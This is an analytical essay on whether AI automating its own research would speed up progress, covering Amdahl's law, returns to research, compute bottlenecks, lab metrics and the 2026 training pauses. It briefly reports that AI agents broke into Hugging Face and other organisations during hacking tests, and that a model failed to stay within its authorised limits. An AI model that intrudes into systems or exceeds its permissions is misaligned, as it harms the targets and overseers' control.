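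In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) explain why automated research might not move the date. People use "recursive self-improvement" for anything from a technology that contributes to its own progress to one that has fully automated it. Cunningham and colleagues instead ask when AI would produce a "self-sustaining acceleration", meaning that progress keeps speeding up even if the supply of researchers, chips and all other outside inputs stays fixed. A laboratory could automate all its research and still fall short of this, because each discovery might make the next one harder.

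Whether the loop accelerates depends on how much of the research AI can do, how quickly discoveries get harder, and how much compute is available for experiments.

### The tenth that AI can't do

Suppose a research project takes 100 days of work, and AI can do 90 of them. The other ten days consist of choosing the question and judging the results, which only a person can do. If a is the share of work that AI can do and s is how many times faster it does that share, then

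speed-up = 1 / ((1 − a) + a/s)

| How much faster AI does its 90% | Days for the whole project | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 55 | 1.8 |
| 10 times | 19 | 5.3 |
| 100 times | 10.9 | 9.2 |
| Instantly | 10 | 10 |

However fast the AI becomes, the project still takes ten days, so the overall gain can't exceed tenfold. Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law.

In a June 2026 essay, Anthropic reported that Claude was writing so much code that human review had become the bottleneck, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. In the same essay, Anthropic imagines companies of 100 people doing the work of 10,000 or even 100,000, The Decoder reports. By the formula, AI would have to do at least 99% of the work in the first case and at least 99.9% in the second.

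If the next model takes over half of the remaining tenth, the maximum gain rises from tenfold to twentyfold. A laboratory might also raise the maximum by replacing some human review with automatic tests. But the last tasks left to people are likely to be the ones AI does worst, so the remaining share may not shrink at a steady pace.

### When discoveries get harder

The second part of the model concerns returns to research. In a hypothetical example, a laboratory takes 12 months to double its algorithmic efficiency. The better algorithms improve its AI, which speeds up research, but the next doubling takes more work because the easy discoveries have already been made.

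| Each doubling speeds up research | Each doubling makes the next one harder | Months for four successive doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 1.2 times | 12, 9.6, 7.7, 6.1 |
| 1.2 times | 1.2 times | 12, 12, 12, 12 |
| 1.2 times | 1.5 times | 12, 15, 18.8, 23.4 |

In the first row, the waits shrink so quickly that an endless series of doublings would fit into five years. Something such as a physical limit would intervene before then. In the last row, progress slows even though AI is helping. Without that help, the second doubling would take 18 months instead of 15, so AI can bring a date forward without making progress accelerate.

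Discoveries have become considerably harder to make in most industries. Cunningham and colleagues cite work on fields from agriculture to semiconductors in which steady progress has required ever more researchers. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) adds that progress can still accelerate in calendar time even as each improvement takes more work, if more contributors work in parallel and share what they find. AI could supply many more contributors, because a laboratory with enough chips can run thousands of copies of a model.

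Cunningham and colleagues express the balance in terms of elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in one quantity that results from a 1% change in another. With everything else fixed, acceleration sustains itself if

(return to research) × (effect of AI's capability on research effort) × (effect of algorithms on AI's capability) > 1

They would estimate the return to research by dividing the past growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. Neither rate is well known. The estimates they collect for yearly gains in efficiency range from 1.5-fold, for small models learning to predict text, to tenfold, for all stages of training combined. If research effort had tripled each year, the lowest figure would give a return of about 0.4 (log 1.5 / log 3) and the highest about 2.1 (log 10 / log 3). At the highest return, the loop would need less than a fifth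 as much help from AI to sustain itself as at the lowest.

They also made a rough calculation with the Epoch Capabilities Index. The loop would sustain itself if each extra point on the index raised the productivity of AI research by at least 15%, but they estimate that each point has raised it by only about 9% since coding agents appeared. Over ten points, a gain of 9% per point compounds to a factor of 2.4, while 15% per point compounds to a factor of 4.

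The 9% figure relies on reports of how much AI speeds up engineers, and people judge this badly. In METR's earlier experiment, programmers worked more slowly with AI tools. Cunningham and colleagues stress how uncertain their data and model are. They also think the return has been rising lately, so they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration soon.

Even a strong feedback loop, with AI speeding up AI research, may accelerate progress only briefly. Suppose two processes each account for half the cost of training a model, and AI can improve only one of them. If AI made that process free, the total cost would fall by half and no further. Some improvements also have low limits. A program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at best become twice as fast.

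The gains may also be narrow. AI might become very good at speeding up code, where a program can check the answer, without improving much at work whose quality is hard to judge. Algorithms would then improve at an accelerating rate while most of the economy changed little. This possibility weakens faster AI research as evidence that transformative AI will arrive early.

In another feedback loop, a more capable model earns more revenue, which pays for more chips to train the next model. Cunningham and colleagues consider it obvious that individual companies already benefit from this loop. They expect the loops that run through the whole economy to work more slowly.

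### Ideas still need experiments

Researchers need chips to test a new training method. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went into final training runs, with the rest going to experiments and other work that never directly reached a product.

How much AI researchers can speed up progress therefore depends on whether clever work can replace experiments. The table compares three assumptions about how labour and compute combine in a laboratory where AI multiplies the researchers' labour by ten.

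| Assumption | Research output if compute is unchanged | Research output if compute triples |
|---|---|---|
| Every experiment needs fixed amounts of both | 1 times | 3 times |
| Output is the square root of labour × compute | 3.2 times | 5.5 times |
| Either can fully replace the other (equal weights) | 5.5 times | 6.5 times |

Under the first assumption, a tenfold increase in labour achieves nothing until the chips arrive. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, two of Cunningham's co-authors, tried to determine which assumption is closest to the truth, but their results were inconclusive.

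Figures published by OpenAI show that the number of experiments per researcher who runs them reached a record in August 2026, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026). But the company had also acquired more compute and better coding agents over the same period, so it is unclear which mattered more. OpenAI later asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answer was 30% of their team's compute or, in a separate question, 40% of its staff. They valued the agents highly, and would rather have lost a given share of their colleagues than the same share of their compute. The questions were hypothetical, but the answers suggest that compute was already scarce.

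### What the laboratories have measured

Laboratories report AI's part in their research in several ways, and the figures are easy to confuse.

| Measure | Figure | What it doesn't capture |
|---|---|---|
| Code that Claude wrote, at Anthropic | About 80%, reported in June 2026 | Deciding what to write and reviewing it |
| Research and development that Claude "led", at Anthropic | 26% in August 2026 | How much faster the whole company progressed |
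| Agents' work for every eight hours of human work, at OpenAI | 3.1 agent-workdays, reported in September 2026 | Whether the work was useful |
| Tasks of four to eight hours that agents finished alone, at OpenAI | 35% in October 2026 | Longer projects and the choice of tasks |

Anthropic's 26% was up from less than 1% in February. The figure covers work that Claude led under human supervision, and Anthropic used its own models to rate the work. In the same month, Anthropic's *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* reported no sustained doubling of the company's pace attributable to AI.

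The two findings are compatible because AI's share of the work can rise rapidly while research speeds up only modestly. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and gave no help with the rest, research would go only 1.35 times as fast (1 / 0.74). To double the speed, AI would have to remove half of the work. AI does help with the other 74%, so the real gain could be higher.

METR later estimated that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled, which suggests that the gain had grown by November. But METR's range was wide enough that the gain might have changed very little.

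OpenAI's agent-workdays measure activity. In June the agents' total effort was still below the human total, so it rose very fast over the summer. By October the median researcher was using $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices. TechRadar points out that such increases don't establish that science is moving faster. Between August and October, agents succeeded on an estimated 69% of communication tasks and 58% of analysis tasks, but only 43% of research infrastructure tasks. Help Net Security reports that researchers rarely used them for high-level planning. The formula for the overall speed-up gives most weight to the work AI does worst, so the speed-up depends more on planning and infrastructure than on the tasks agents do best.

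Better evidence would compare progress itself with and without AI's help. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published in November, Jakub Pachocki released the company's record of its models' error on text. The error fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4 and has since fallen below 0.8, with most of the recent improvement coming in 2026. Pachocki attributes that recent improvement mainly to long-term research and investment in compute, and only a small part of it to automation, though he adds that AI contributed meaningfully to the design of the latest models.

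Zvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* reports that the researcher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is a measurement artefact. Zvi doubts this, but notes that OpenAI tested on only a small amount of text. If Pachocki is right, the acceleration of 2026 isn't proof that the feedback loop is strong.

Pachocki expects AI's contribution to grow, perhaps abruptly. OpenAI had been giving its models open mathematical problems for over a year when a new model, with an error of about 0.76, started to solve important ones in quick succession. He thinks a similar "avalanche" of advances in training methods is conceivable as soon as 2027. The mathematical results are a striking precedent, but proofs don't need experiments, and Pachocki admits that deep learning relies on them more. The supply of compute could therefore hold back rapid advances in AI research, even if it wouldn't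 have done so in mathematics.

OpenAI's safety ratings also changed in the second half of the year. The company's *Preparedness Framework* tracks AI self-improvement as one of three areas of serious risk. Its April 2025 version set the "High" threshold at a model that helps OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published in July, reported that no model in the GPT-5.6 family reached that threshold.

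OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra High for AI self-improvement in its November system card. Zvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes the passage, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports the same rating. Astra was the first model with this rating that OpenAI had released outside the company. OpenAI's tests included finding the cause of failed experiments, writing faster programs for its chips, and training a small language model to a set standard in less time. A model that passes these tests would be very useful to a laboratory, but they cover only parts of a researcher's job and give little evidence about who chooses the research direction.

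OpenAI said in September that fully autonomous self-improvement "is not happening today", according to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks*. Evidence up to November indicated that AI was speeding up research meaningfully and that the effect was growing, but nobody had shown that it could sustain an acceleration without more people and chips.

### The pauses of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. OpenAI then paused some of its reinforcement learning for about two weeks while it strengthened security, and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. It also stopped any work on Astra that didn't meet its new security requirements, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Anthropic, whose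 models had broken into three organisations during tests, announced on 31 August that it had paused its riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks.

OpenAI paused the training of its most capable models in late September, for the second time in three months, after further incidents with its agents. It resumed in October with stronger protection and the models cut off from the internet, according to The Insider's *OpenAI выпустила ИИ-модель для кибербезопасности GPT-6 Cyber*.

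These pauses lasted weeks, and they probably delayed transformative AI by less than that. Suppose a laboratory stops training for three months but keeps buying chips and looking for better algorithms. If its effective compute grows tenfold a year, it will have 1.8 times as much at the end of the pause as at the start. Its next model will be late but can be larger, and the models after that may arrive on schedule. The schedule slips by the full three months only if the chip purchases and the research stop too.

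Competition further limits the effect of a pause. Lifland and Kokotajlo estimate that the leading company in 2025 was at most two months ahead. If the leader stops for a year and a rival two months behind continues, the pause delays the first system with a given ability by only two months.

This is why laboratories that favour a slower pace ask for coordination. In a June essay, Anthropic called for a verifiable global mechanism to slow or temporarily halt the development of leading models. In September, Dario Amodei proposed three steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier*: outside evaluators working inside the laboratories, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first, and OpenAI promised to do the same.

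On 16 November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that it was starting with four organisations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Embedded evaluators don't themselves slow anything down, but rivals are more likely to accept a joint slowdown if somebody independent can confirm that each is keeping to it.

Pachocki also favours a conditional slowdown. In September he wrote that laboratories should strengthen their safeguards as they develop more capable systems, and coordinate a slowdown when they need time to build confidence in those safeguards (Kumari, *OpenAI urges caution as AI development shows signs of self-improvement*). In November he proposed more specifically that developers agree on a minimum level of error on text for all models, to remain in place until people can better monitor AI's behaviour.

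A rule like that needs a measure that works for every laboratory, and Pachocki lists several difficulties with his. Developers train and test on different text, so their scores aren't directly comparable. The measure also ignores gains from step-by-step reasoning, so a laboratory could stay within the limit and still make considerable progress.

Governments could slow every laboratory in their territory at once, but as of November the US government had mostly relied on the companies' consent. Sam Altman, head of OpenAI, said that under the White House accord of September the laboratories agreed to set safety standards and best practices. The accord is voluntary, so it can't force any of them to wait. OpenAI has asked for international standards, and Pachocki has suggested that companies' own safety rules could become widely mandatory. If governments made such standards mandatory, dates would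 depend on how long developers take to meet them as well as to build the system.

### Capability, release and effect

Delays in training, release and use have different consequences, so a forecast should specify which of three dates it concerns. The capability date is when a developer first has a system with the required ability. The release date is when customers can use it, and the impact date is when its effects on the economy or society reach a given size.

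For example, OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved the release because, in internal tests, the model didn't reliably stay within the limits of what it was authorised to do. This didn't change when OpenAI reached that level of capability, because the model already existed. On 17 November, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* announced the release of a stronger version, so customers waited a few weeks longer.

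| Event | Capability date | Release date | Impact date |
|---|---|---|---|
| A laboratory pauses training | Later, unless a rival gets there first | Usually later | Usually later |
| A laboratory shelves a finished model | Unchanged for that model | Later | Usually later |
| A laboratory releases a model but restricts some abilities | Unchanged | Later for the restricted abilities | Later in the fields that need them |
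| Customers adopt a model slowly, or the law limits its use | Unchanged | Unchanged | Later |

These dates also affect one another. A laboratory can use an unreleased model in its own research, so the feedback loop may continue before the public has access. The laboratory could even run experiments on the chips that would have served customers, which would bring the next capability date forward. But an unreleased model earns no revenue, and with less revenue the laboratory can eventually buy fewer chips.

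A company can release a model without releasing all of its abilities, as OpenAI did with Astra. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI rated the model Critical for cybersecurity, which meant it needed stronger safeguards. OpenAI then released a public version that refuses advanced hacking requests, so the model's full cybersecurity abilities have a later release date than the rest of it.

Most forecasts from laboratory leaders are for when AI will reach some level of capability, whereas transformative AI is defined by its impact on society. A law that kept AI out of hospitals, courts and schools for ten years could delay transformative AI without making Legg's or Hassabis's forecast of AGI wrong. Automated research can also lengthen the delay between capability and impact, because it speeds up laboratory work much more easily than it speeds up the decisions of customers and regulators.

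### The same list on different dates

Suppose transformative AI needs five more orders of magnitude of effective compute, as well as continual learning and better research taste, and that laboratories will develop both along the way. Training compute grows fourfold a year. Algorithms improve threefold a year at the present speed of research, and AI multiplies that speed by the amount in the first column.

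| Speed of algorithmic research | Wait without a pause | Wait with a one-year halt to everything |
|---|---|---|
| Present speed | 4.6 years | 5.6 years |
| 1.35 times as fast | 4.0 years | 5.0 years |
| Twice as fast | 3.2 years | 4.2 years |
| Ten times as fast | 0.9 years | 1.9 years |

The waits run from under a year to more than five and a half, yet every case requires the same compute and the same two abilities. Someone who had the list exactly right in 2026 could still get the date wrong by years, because the date also depends on how well AI does research and on what companies and governments decide. The last row is an extreme case because it assumes that a tenfold speed-up begins at once and that discoveries don't get harder. The evidence so far supports neither assumption.

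If AI does the same work in half the time, the list stays the same. But an AI doing the research might also shorten the list by finding a design that makes one of the two abilities unnecessary, or lengthen it by discovering an obstacle that no person had noticed.

A pause can lengthen the list too. Under Pachocki's proposal, developers could not go past the agreed limit until somebody had invented, for example, a successor to monitoring models by reading their written reasoning. That invention would not make models more capable, but the date of transformative AI would depend on it, and nobody has a schedule for it.
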